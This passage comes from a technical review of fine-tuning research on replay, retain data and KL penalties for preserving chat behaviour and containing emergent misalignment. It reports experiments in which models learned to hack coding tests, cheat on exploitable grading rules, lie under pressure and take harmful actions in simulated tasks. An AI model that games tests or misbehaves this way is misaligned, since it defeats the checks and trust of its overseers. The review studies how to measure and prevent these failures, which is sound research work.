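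Khursheed and colleagues ran something like an ablation of this later training by repeating it with a reward for following the constitution on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change, but the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the mathematical versions after 120 steps.

In a second experiment, they rewarded the models for hacking the tests in coding tasks. The original model's hacking rate on one held-out set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to hack too. Adding constitution questions as retain data, at about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the hacking. Some of these questions were about not gaming a measure, but they were short conversations, whereas the hacking took place over many rounds of editing and running code. The researchers suggest that constitution tasks in the same kind of coding environment might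 work better.

Several effects of character training did survive further training. After the same coding training, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". After training on the dangerous requests, lying under pressure rose in the original model but barely rose in the character-trained ones. Scores on GPQA and IFBench dipped only slightly. But in the simulated office tasks, training on the dangerous requests made every model take harmful actions more often.

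The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both experiments, while the preference for America often eroded. Neither experiment rewarded a change in either preference, and the erosion happened even when training still rewarded the constitution. The preference for America may have eroded more because it affects answers on many subjects, which gives later training more chances to change it, whereas the cheese rule concerns twelve names. Each constitution went through character training only once, on one model, so the difference needs to be replicated. A repeat could also vary the weight of a KL penalty that uses the character-trained model as its reference, and measure the penalty on coding tasks as well as on conversations about the rules.

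## Who writes the retained answers: replay generated by the model itself

A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's chat model rarely has its original training data. The museum can collect its own refund letters, but not the conversations that taught the model to be polite, follow instructions and write code. It can still give prompts to the original model and keep the answers as retain data. Training on such self-generated replay amounts to a forward KL penalty, and Kaczér and colleagues found that it protected their larger model well when they interleaved it with the fine-tuning data.

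Researchers have mostly tested replay while teaching models facts, languages or programming, so applying their results to personas is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for damage to general chat behaviour, because a model can stop following instructions whatever it is learning. It is less safe for how well the model learns the persona. Replayed answers rarely conflict with a new fact about enzymes, because few of them involve enzymes, but they may conflict with a persona that is meant to show in every answer.

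### Text sampled without a prompt

Marek and colleagues generate replay without storing any examples. In a small demonstration, they trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Accuracy on the old tasks collapsed with each new task when the model trained without replay, and replay prevented this forgetting entirely.

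Language models can generate ordinary text for their own replay because their initial training teaches them to write whole documents. The model receives a start-of-document token and then samples one token after another from its own probabilities. Marek and colleagues tested this by training a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages and then fine-tuning it on mathematical text. A KL penalty on the model's own samples preserved its earlier predictions about as well as a penalty on the real web pages. With LoRA, which developers often use to limit forgetting, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

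Chat models are harder to sample from because their later training usually covers only the assistant's side of a conversation, so they may not be able to invent realistic user messages. Marek and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the start token alone, with no chat formatting, and it produced the beginnings of a clinical-trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. A KL penalty on the sampled text almost eliminated the resulting loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

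None of these samples is a conversation, though. A museum that used them would train its chatbot to keep its old predictions on text about clinical trials and Python, and the museum couldn't tell from multiple-choice tests whether the chatbot could still answer a letter.

Replay is also limited by the model's capacity, whatever samples are used. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model stores two to four bits per weight, so one with six million weights can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained models of this size and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full. With a strong KL penalty, such models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

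Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but training then took proportionally more steps. With replay, the model learned quickly at a high learning rate and still forgot little.

A persona contains little information, so capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle in a model with billions of weights. Capacity might be the obstacle in the smallest open models, since developers have trained some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. However, most of the evidence comes from models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used a model the size of a usable chat model.

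### Replaying conversations

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) studied how fine-tuning on facts affects a chat model's conversation. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned each of three models with three to four billion weights (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical research. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, fell by 45 points on average. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and coding fell by 28 to 36 points. MMLU scores barely changed, because they were calculated by comparing the probabilities of the four answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything.

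The models had become terse. Answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, and the fine-tuned model wrote one sentence that included a capital letter. Persona fine-tuning could easily have the same effect. If the museum's playful answers to children are two lines long, its refund letters may also shrink to two lines, whether or not they become playful.

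For the retain set, Shi and colleagues took 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Each original model answered every prompt once, in its normal chat format and in at most 512 tokens. Each training step combined 32 examples containing new facts with 32 replayed answers, and applied a forward KL penalty of weight 0.25 to the replayed answers. They also tried other texts and another loss at the same weight. The table shows averages over the three models and two subjects. Forgetting is the average decline on the five tests, and the gain on new facts is the rise in correct answers to 512 reworded questions, both in percentage points.

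| Anchor | IFEval | Forgetting | Gain on new facts | Answer length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 | 11% |
| KL on the new facts' own text | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 19% |
| KL on text sampled without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 62% |
| Ordinary loss on a dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 74% |
| Ordinary loss on the model's own answers | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 | 82% |
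| KL on the model's own answers | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 85% |

Text sampled without a prompt removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and replayed conversations removed over 90%. This suggests that Marek and colleagues' good result with Llama may not extend to chat behaviour, because they measured forgetting only on multiple-choice tests. Shi and colleagues copied their sampling method but not the rest of their training procedure, so a stronger penalty on the same text might have worked better.

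The penalty on the new facts' own text did little for conversation. It covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the replay, which may partly explain why it helped less.

The comparison between the dataset's answers and the model's own answers used the same prompts and loss, so it is close to the one that Azarbal and colleagues did not run. Forgetting was more than twice as high with the dataset's answers. Better quality is unlikely to be why the original models' answers caused less forgetting, since nobody checked whether they were correct and 39% of them were cut off at the length limit. Training on the dataset's answers also lowered SmolLM3's MMLU score by 12 and 18 points, while the other methods kept it within 5 points of its starting score. Shi and colleagues did not measure the quality of either set, so quality could still explain part of the difference, but their results make it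 harder to argue that who wrote the answers doesn't matter.

Replacing the KL penalty with ordinary training on the model's own answers raised forgetting only from 2.4 to 3.1 points, so a developer loses little by choosing this more convenient method.

### What replay cost in new facts

On average, replay did not reduce how many new facts the models learned. The exception was SmolLM3 on engineering, where replay cut the gain from 7.6 points to 5.7, a loss of a quarter. In the other five combinations of model and subject, the gain was slightly larger with replay. Shi and colleagues chose a replay weight of 0.25 after also trying 1 and 4. A weight of 4 cut Qwen3's gain by a quarter while reducing forgetting only slightly further. They chose the weight using the engineering data, but it also worked on the biomedical data and on Phi-4-mini without further tuning.

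The five tests resemble the five kinds of replay prompt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test behaviour absent from the replay, such as refusing dangerous requests. That gap is serious for persona fine-tuning because emergent misalignment appears on open-ended questions about life and power, which a mix of mathematics, code and translation may not cover.

### The replay mix in Jupiter-N

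Drayson (2026), in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes replay in a much larger model intended for real use. Jupiter-N is a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, with additional training in Welsh, British culture and the use of a computer terminal. NVIDIA has published Nemotron's training data, so Drayson could combine the model's own answers with some of the original examples. The replay has three parts:

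| Replay data | Examples | Share of all examples | Tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron's answers to chat and instruction prompts | 8,200 | 7.1% | 13.3 million | 1.9% |
| Longer reasoning written by Nemotron | 2,060 | 1.8% | 3.3 million | 0.5% |
| Original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 12.9% | 52.0 million | 7.3% |

Drayson says that 22% of the examples are "on-policy", meaning that the unmodified model generated them. This figure matches the total of all three parts, but the third part comes from Nemotron's training data, which the finished model would not necessarily write itself. About 9% of the examples are clearly self-generated replay.

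Replay's share also depends on how one counts. Terminal sessions average about 20,000 tokens each and make up 84% of all tokens, which leaves replay with 10%. But training used sequences of 2,048 tokens, and if the code cuts every example at that length, replay's share rises to roughly 30%. Anyone copying the recipe at "22%" could end up with a much weaker or stronger anchor than Drayson had.

Before the main run, Drayson tried different data mixes on a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Fine-tuning without synthetic replay lowered IFEval from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 85.8% to 81.7%. With synthetic replay, IFEval recovered to 88.2% but GSM8K was 81.1%. The replay prompts came from UltraChat's everyday conversations, which may explain why they helped with following instructions but not with mathematics. The evidence is thin, because the IFEval recovery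 amounts to about 11 of 541 prompts and Drayson warns that other training settings changed between runs.

In later small runs, replay didn't fully protect instruction following. With reasoning switched off, the original model scored 83.7% on IFEval and the model trained with replay scored 80.0%. The score fell to 76.9% after Drayson added synthetic Welsh conversations. This was one reason for including the original instruction data in the final mix.

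The finished model kept its mathematical ability, scoring 94.0% on GSM8K against 93.6% before. With reasoning off, it improved on both instruction tests and completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a test of malicious requests to agents (73.4%, down from 78.6%). Drayson does not describe a run of the 120-billion-parameter model without replay, so the low learning rate or the use of LoRA might have preserved these abilities anyway.

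Jupiter-N is the closest of these models to a persona experiment. Its training set includes 2,000 answers about the model's own name, maker and values, and 1,410 answers that draw on British customs. Nemotron wrote the identity answers under a system prompt describing Jupiter-N. Drayson then removed the prompt, much as Maiya and colleagues removed the constitution in character training. But the published tests don't measure how often the model gives its new name or sounds British, so they can't show whether replay weakened either behavior.

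### A KL penalty without separate replay

Instead of generating replay, a developer could add a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the new documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, 2026) used this as a baseline for their own method. They trained four chat models on 5,000 invented news stories that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and separately on 3,226 biomedical documents. The penalty had weight β = 0.1, which they consider relatively strong. They don't state the direction of the KL divergence or which text the penalty covers, but the baseline uses no other data, so the penalty was presumably computed on the documents themselves.

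The table compares plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus the penalty. "New knowledge" is the change in accuracy on questions about the documents. "Other skills" is the average change on IFEval, mathematics and coding. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Documents | New knowledge, plain | With KL | Other skills, plain | With KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +25.4 | +24.6 | −16.5 | −12.3 |
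| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +15.0 | +13.6 | −10.6 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | News | +18.2 | +10.9 | −12.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | News | +19.1 | +14.5 | −9.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | +7.2 | +8.2 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | +1.4 | +1.9 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Biomedical | +5.3 | 0.0 | −5.3 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Biomedical | +13.2 | +9.6 | +1.6 | +0.9 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the penalty reduced the new knowledge learned by a fifth and the damage by a quarter. The rows vary widely, and the biomedical test has only 209 questions, so its smaller differences amount to a few answers. Even so, the penalty compares poorly with InstructReplay, which prevented over 90% of the forgetting with no loss of new facts on average.

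Simply lowering the learning rate worked better. At the lower rate, Qwen2.5-7B gained 20.8 points of new knowledge on the news stories and lost only 1.8 points on the other skills. This agrees with what Marek and colleagues found in small models, and makes the learning rate an obvious control in any test of a penalty.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also had each model rephrase the documents before training on them. This didn't reliably reduce forgetting. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 49.9% after training on the rephrased news stories, compared with 75.5% after training on the original text. Having the model rephrase the new material therefore doesn't replace having it write replay on other subjects.

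Their own method makes the KL divergence the main loss. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence, and the model in training has to match those predictions without seeing the beginning. On the news stories, Qwen2.5-7B gained 28.7 points on new knowledge and lost 3.7 on the other skills, the best combination for that model. Dhoot and colleagues trained risk-averse agents similarly, with a constitution in place of the document.

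They also found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that chat training had improved most, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. The default persona is also largely a product of chat training, so it may be just as fragile. Divergence on the training text did not reliably predict forgetting. For news, more divergence went with more forgetting, but for biomedical documents the correlation was negative in three of four cases. This is weak evidence because each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, but it suggests that the very strong relationship Shenfeld and colleagues found may not hold everywhere.

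### When a penalty on the training batch works

A penalty on the training batch can work very well if the batch contains the right examples. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. They also trained the model for one pass on the known facts alone, froze a copy, and used it as the reference for a forward KL penalty during the rest of training. With this method, accuracy dropped by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

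Half of this batch was in effect retain data. The known facts had the same form as the test questions, and the reference model already answered them correctly. The reference model had also learned the required answer format, so the penalty didn't discourage it. The equivalent for the museum would be to mix serious letters with the playful answers and apply the penalty to both.

The new facts may have survived because a test that takes the model's most likely answer can count a fact as learned even when the model is unsure of it. For example, a fact still passes if a penalty leaves half of the probability on the new answer and spreads the rest over many wrong ones. Uptake of a playful manner depends on how often the manner appears, so it falls by half if the manner appears only half the time.

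Kaplan and colleagues also found that a million new facts about entities named with random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, whereas facts about entities with realistic invented names did cause forgetting. The forgetting therefore depended on how much the new entities overlapped with old ones inside the model, rather than on its capacity. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' toy problem, where words for sadness were the hardest to protect from a change to words for happiness.

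### Repairing a model with its own parent

Replay usually takes place during the training that might do damage. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea afterwards in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, using an unreleased branch of a model for English and eight Indian languages. They had used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers preferred by a judge, a second model that compares answers. The model got better at code and knowledge questions but began to elaborate. When asked to copy an answer out of a passage, it now put the answer in a sentence.

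The standard score for this task, F1, measures how many words the answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "1889" and the model writes "The tower opened in 1889", the score is 0.33 instead of 1 because four of the five words are extra. Scores on such extractive questions fell by 24 to 38 points. In translation into English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the source text.

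To repair this, Raj and colleagues trained the damaged model to match its parent, the model as it was before the judge training. The damaged model answered 29,988 prompts, and at each token they compared its next-token probabilities with the parent's over the parent's 64 most likely tokens, using the average of forward and reverse KL as the loss. The prompts were mathematics and multiple-choice questions in all nine languages, with no extraction, translation or code.

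After 20 steps, the model had recovered 81% of what it had lost on six tests. It recovered 74% to 99% on the four extractive tests, and its translation performance returned to its earlier level. It kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. It kept only a third of its gain on graduate-level science questions.

### Why distant prompts were enough here

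In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, retained corrections about distant subjects didn't stop a model from agreeing with wrong divisors. Raj and colleagues attribute their success to the detail of the parent's predictions, which supervise every token instead of giving one reward per answer. That probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the coloured-points problem, the retained answers also matched the original model's, yet those for "pizza" didn't protect other foods.

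A more important difference may be whether training still encouraged the unwanted behavior. Azarbal and colleagues' model was still learning to agree about divisors while it saw the corrections, so it could use the subject as a cue for when to agree. During Raj and colleagues' repair, the judge no longer rewarded elaborate answers, so the model would earn no extra reward by staying wordy on extractive questions while becoming terse on multiple-choice ones.

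The lost behaviours, brevity and the choice of language, also affect almost every answer, so a multiple-choice question in Hindi can bring back both. By contrast, a correction about a capital city contains no arithmetic. The model wrote the answers during the repair, so its new habits appeared in the text and the loss could act on them directly. Thirty thousand prompts in nine languages also cover a far wider range of cases than a few hundred examples.

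Part of the recovery may come from moving back towards the parent. Averaging the weights of the two models, with no prompts or training, recovered 41% of the loss on extractive questions, compared with 84% for distillation. Distillation also changed behaviour that didn't need repair. IFEval scores fell by 2.6 points, and scores on school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points even though the prompts included mathematics. On some tasks, the model more often gave an empty answer or failed to stop.

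This loss does not protect what the model learned from the judge training. It is lowest when the model matches its parent, so the surviving gains depend partly on stopping early, and Raj and colleagues evaluated only step 20 of a 100-step run. A museum that repaired its chatbot this way might restore its serious refund letters using prompts unrelated to refunds, but the jokes for children would also fade if training went on long enough. To keep the jokes, the museum could add the children's questions to the prompts and use the playful model as the teacher for those questions.

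## Does a stronger anchor contain the trait or only weaken it?

The museum could remove most of the puns from its refund letters without an anchor by stopping the playful training early, but the chatbot would then joke less with everyone, including children. A KL penalty or retain data might reduce spillover in the same way, by weakening the training. To find out, we have to compare the anchored model's spillover with that of an unanchored model at the same level of uptake. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how spillover and uptake move together, and their results provide a baseline for this comparison.

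### Uptake and spillover on one line

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to adopt either an unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, or a sycophantic one, which confirms users' mistaken beliefs. They trained the unsafe persona on questions about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested it on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. They trained the sycophantic persona on law or medicine and also tested it on finance, security and sport. For every model they tried learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01, which produced some models that had hardly learned the persona and others that showed it almost all the time.

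Plotted as ordinary percentages, rates like these tend to follow a curve, because neither can go below 0 or above 100. The probit transform stretches out the two ends of the scale. It replaces a rate $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Rates below 50% become negative, so 16% is −1 and 2% is about −2. On this scale the relationship is roughly a straight line:

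$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{spillover})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{uptake}).$$

Suppose that for the museum $\alpha$ is −1. The table shows how often refund letters would contain jokes at two possible slopes:

| Uptake | Probit of uptake | Spillover, β = 0.6 | Spillover, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −2 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 15.9% | −1 | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| 50.0% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 34.5% | 50.0% |
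| 97.7% | 2 | 57.9% | 84.1% |

If the museum trained less and uptake fell from 84% to 50%, spillover would fall by more than half at either slope. An anchor that produced the same drops in uptake and spillover would only have weakened the trait, not contained it.

The main results cover 14 pairs of a training subject and a test subject. For each pair, a single line fitted all five models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. For unsafe advice on medicine and DIY, it was 0.97. One of the models, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture from the others, so the pattern isn't limited to one model family.

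Predicting a new model's spillover is harder than fitting a line to models already tested. Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four, and used the left-out model's uptake to predict its spillover. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than using the left-out model's own average spillover.

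OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. An error of 10 points is also too large for a developer who needs spillover below 5%. Such a developer should fit the line to their own model, since fits to individual models had a median $R^2$ of 0.93 for unsafe advice.

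### Settings that move a model along the line

Most training settings moved the models along the line without changing its slope much. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of examples, epochs, batch size and weight decay on Qwen2.5-14B. They also compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 256 with training all the weights. For unsafe advice, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full training, and by at most 0.13 across weight decay values. Lowering the learning rate reduced spillover mainly by reducing uptake.

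The weight decay result is less informative than it looks. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, in proportion to the learning rate. A baseline run has only 128 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 even the strongest setting would shrink the weights by about 0.01% in total, which is unlikely to change the slope.

Mukherjee and colleagues group LoRA rank and weight decay together as "regularization", a word that other researchers also use for KL penalties. They tested neither a KL penalty nor retain data in the main experiments or appendices, so their conclusion that regularization mostly weakens the trait doesn't cover either remedy. Retain data may also have a different effect because they show the model examples where the trait doesn't belong, whereas LoRA rank and weight decay restrict the weights regardless of what the model writes.

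Changing which layers were trained did alter the slope. From medicine to DIY, it was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. To check that this wasn't just weaker learning, they paired runs on the first layers with runs on the last layers whose uptake differed by at most two points. Across 1,450 pairs, training the last layers lowered the spillover rate by a median of only 2 points. But in the 376 pairs where both models had an uptake of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and spillover was lower in 94% of pairs. Spillover of unsafe advice can therefore fall a long way while uptake barely changes.

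The choice of layers made no such difference to sycophancy, and the models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the training subject. The format of the data may be part of the reason. In the paper's printed examples, from both law and medicine, the user gives a name and then a mistaken belief ("I'm David, and I believe that…"). A model could learn to agree with messages in this form on any subject. If so, retain data on other subjects should include messages in the same form, with replies that correct the mistaken belief.

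### The KL penalty compared with the line

Kaczér and colleagues published the rates needed for a rough test of their KL penalty on the training text. Neither they nor Mukherjee's team made the calculation below, which assumes that the probit line also holds for Kaczér and colleagues' data.

Training the 7B Qwen model on bad medical advice without a safeguard produced 51.73% uptake and 19.75% general misalignment, or 0.04 and −0.85 on the probit scale. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, uptake fell to 35.77%, or −0.36. If the penalty had only weakened the training, and general misalignment fell one probit unit for each unit of uptake (a slope of 1), misalignment would also have fallen by 0.41 units, to −1.26, or 10.4%. The observed rate was 1.58%, which weaker training alone would explain only if the slope were about 3.2.

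Assuming a slope of 1 also favors the view that the penalty only weakened the training. Mukherjee and colleagues found slopes of 0.56 to 0.70 for medicine and DIY, depending on the judge. A slope of 0.6 would predict 13.7%, which is even further from the observed rate.

However, the penalty also made the answers more coherent, and the published rates don't count incoherent answers as misaligned. Among coherent answers, uptake fell much further, from 76% to 37%, so weaker training alone should produce a larger drop in spillover. The table repeats the calculation at each penalty weight, for all answers and for coherent answers only. The predictions assume a slope of 1, and all figures are percentages.

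| λ | Uptake | General, predicted | General, observed | Uptake, coherent only | General, predicted | General, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7 | – | 19.8 | 76.2 | – | 22.2 |
| 0.01 | 53.4 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 73.1 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| 0.03 | 52.5 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 65.6 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 35.8 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 37.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The observed rate is below the prediction in every row, so the penalty probably contains the trait to some extent. But the margin is small among coherent answers. At λ = 0.1, weaker training would account for about nine tenths of the fall in general misalignment if the slope is 1, and about two thirds if it is 0.6.

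The observed rates are also lower than the line predicts for the other datasets. At λ = 0.1, counting all answers, the line predicts 10.1% for legal advice, 11.8% for security and 0.7% for code. The observed rates were 2.2%, 2.0% and 0.4%. Counting only coherent answers lowers the predictions, but all three are still above the observed rates. For the 32B model trained on medical advice, the prediction based only on coherent answers is 7.5% and the observed rate is 2.5%.

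Selected interleaving is a much clearer case of containment. With 5% of this retain data, general misalignment fell from 19.75% to 1.48%. Weaker training can't explain any of that fall, because uptake on medical advice was 52.35%, as high as without a safeguard. Counting only coherent answers hardly changes this result, because interleaving left the share of incoherent medical answers almost the same. The penalty under the default prompt in the goblin experiments also contained the trait, since it cut spillover while uptake rose slightly.

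The calculation for the KL penalty has two weaknesses. Each rate comes from a single training run, so a gap of 2 points, as in the coherent-only figures for λ = 0.1, could be partly noise. Also, the general questions are about things like what to do when bored, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues tested advice on other practical subjects, so the line may not hold for the general questions.

The two teams also used different judges, which greatly affects the rates. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 medical and DIY answers both ways, and found 25.4% unsafe under their own instructions but only 4.3% under the 30-point rule that Kaczér's team used. The slopes were similar, so the choice of judge is a smaller problem for this calculation than for comparing rates directly.

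A direct test would be to train the same Qwen model on the same medical data without a penalty, at several lower learning rates, and see whether general misalignment at 36% uptake is closer to 10% or to 2%. This test would not rely on a borrowed line.

### Twenty-nine learning schedules

A learning rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Different schedules could lead a model to different solutions, some narrower than others. Zhang and colleagues tested 29 schedules on one combination of model and data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

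Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one model had a lower training loss but was still better aligned on other questions. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the largest alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With at least 200 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. They conclude that no schedule led to a meaningfully better solution, and that training loss still largely determined how misaligned a model became.

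Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of the 24 questions, so chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap in the first result. More probably, a schedule happened to do well on a few particular questions. A developer who tries many values of λ on the same short list of questions and reports the best one could easily mistake this for containment. Kaczér's team used the same 24 questions.

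Training loss is an imperfect measure of uptake because it also falls when a model learns the wording or length of the answers. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how often they give risky advice. The study used only one model and one dataset, so it can't rule out that schedules matter elsewhere. Its result does agree with the finding that learning rate and training length mostly move models along a line.

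Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why schedules might not help. Fine-tuning moved the model's internal activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They suggest that a model can't learn when not to generalize unless the training examples are diverse enough and easy enough to tell apart. Every schedule uses the same examples, so changing the schedule adds no information about when not to generalize. Retain data add that information, which may be why interleaving reduced spillover without reducing uptake.

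### How to report the trade-off

A single result such as "the penalty cut spillover by 92%" is hard to interpret, because lower uptake could account for much of the reduction. Dividing spillover by uptake gives a fair comparison only between models with similar uptake, because the ratio can rise with uptake even along a single line. On the museum's line with a slope of 1, it rises from 0.14 at 16% uptake to 0.59 at 84%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses such a ratio in experiments on an artificial set of tasks. For one hard task, the ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when the model had seen more of the misaligned behaviour in pretraining. The paper concludes that stronger misalignment on the trained task doesn't fully explain the wider spread, but higher uptake alone could also raise the ratio.

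It is better to compare spillover directly at matched uptake. Kaczér and colleagues happen to have four medical runs of the 7B model in which uptake differs by less than one point. All figures are percentages:

| Safeguard | Uptake | General misalignment | Uptake, coherent only | General, coherent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 19.8 | 76.2 | 22.2 |
| KL, λ = 0.03 | 52.5 | 10.3 | 65.6 | 10.6 |
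| Interleaving, 5% | 52.0 | 4.4 | 75.4 | 5.1 |
| Selected interleaving, 5% | 52.4 | 1.5 | 76.7 | 1.7 |

At the same uptake, the penalty halves general misalignment and selected interleaving removes over 90% of it. The uptake match is not exact for the penalty, which reduces uptake among coherent answers by about 11 points (last two columns). Reports should therefore state how they count incoherent answers, or give results both with and without them.

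Matches like these happen by luck, but a developer can produce them on purpose by training at several values of λ, including zero, and plotting spillover against uptake on the probit scale. The values should be closest together where uptake begins to fall, which for medical advice is between 0.03 and 0.1. The developer also needs a second curve, from models trained without an anchor at lower learning rates or for fewer steps. If the two curves coincide, the anchor only weakens the trait. If the anchor's curve is lower, the vertical gap at a given uptake measures how much the anchor contains the trait. The developer needs to test retain data the same way, varying the share of retain examples instead of λ.

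To do this, the museum might test perhaps five values of λ and five learning rates, running each setting three times to show the noise, for a total of 30 short training runs. It would then choose the uptake it needs, say jokes in 80% of answers to children, and compare how many refund letters contain jokes at that point on each curve. An anchor whose curve never reaches 80% is unsuitable, even if few of the letters contain jokes.

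The length of training also belongs in the report, because protection can wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in selected internal features of the model instead of changes in its output probabilities. This prevented emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued with the penalty still in place. A KL penalty might behave the same way, so a value of λ chosen after one pass needs checking again before a longer run.
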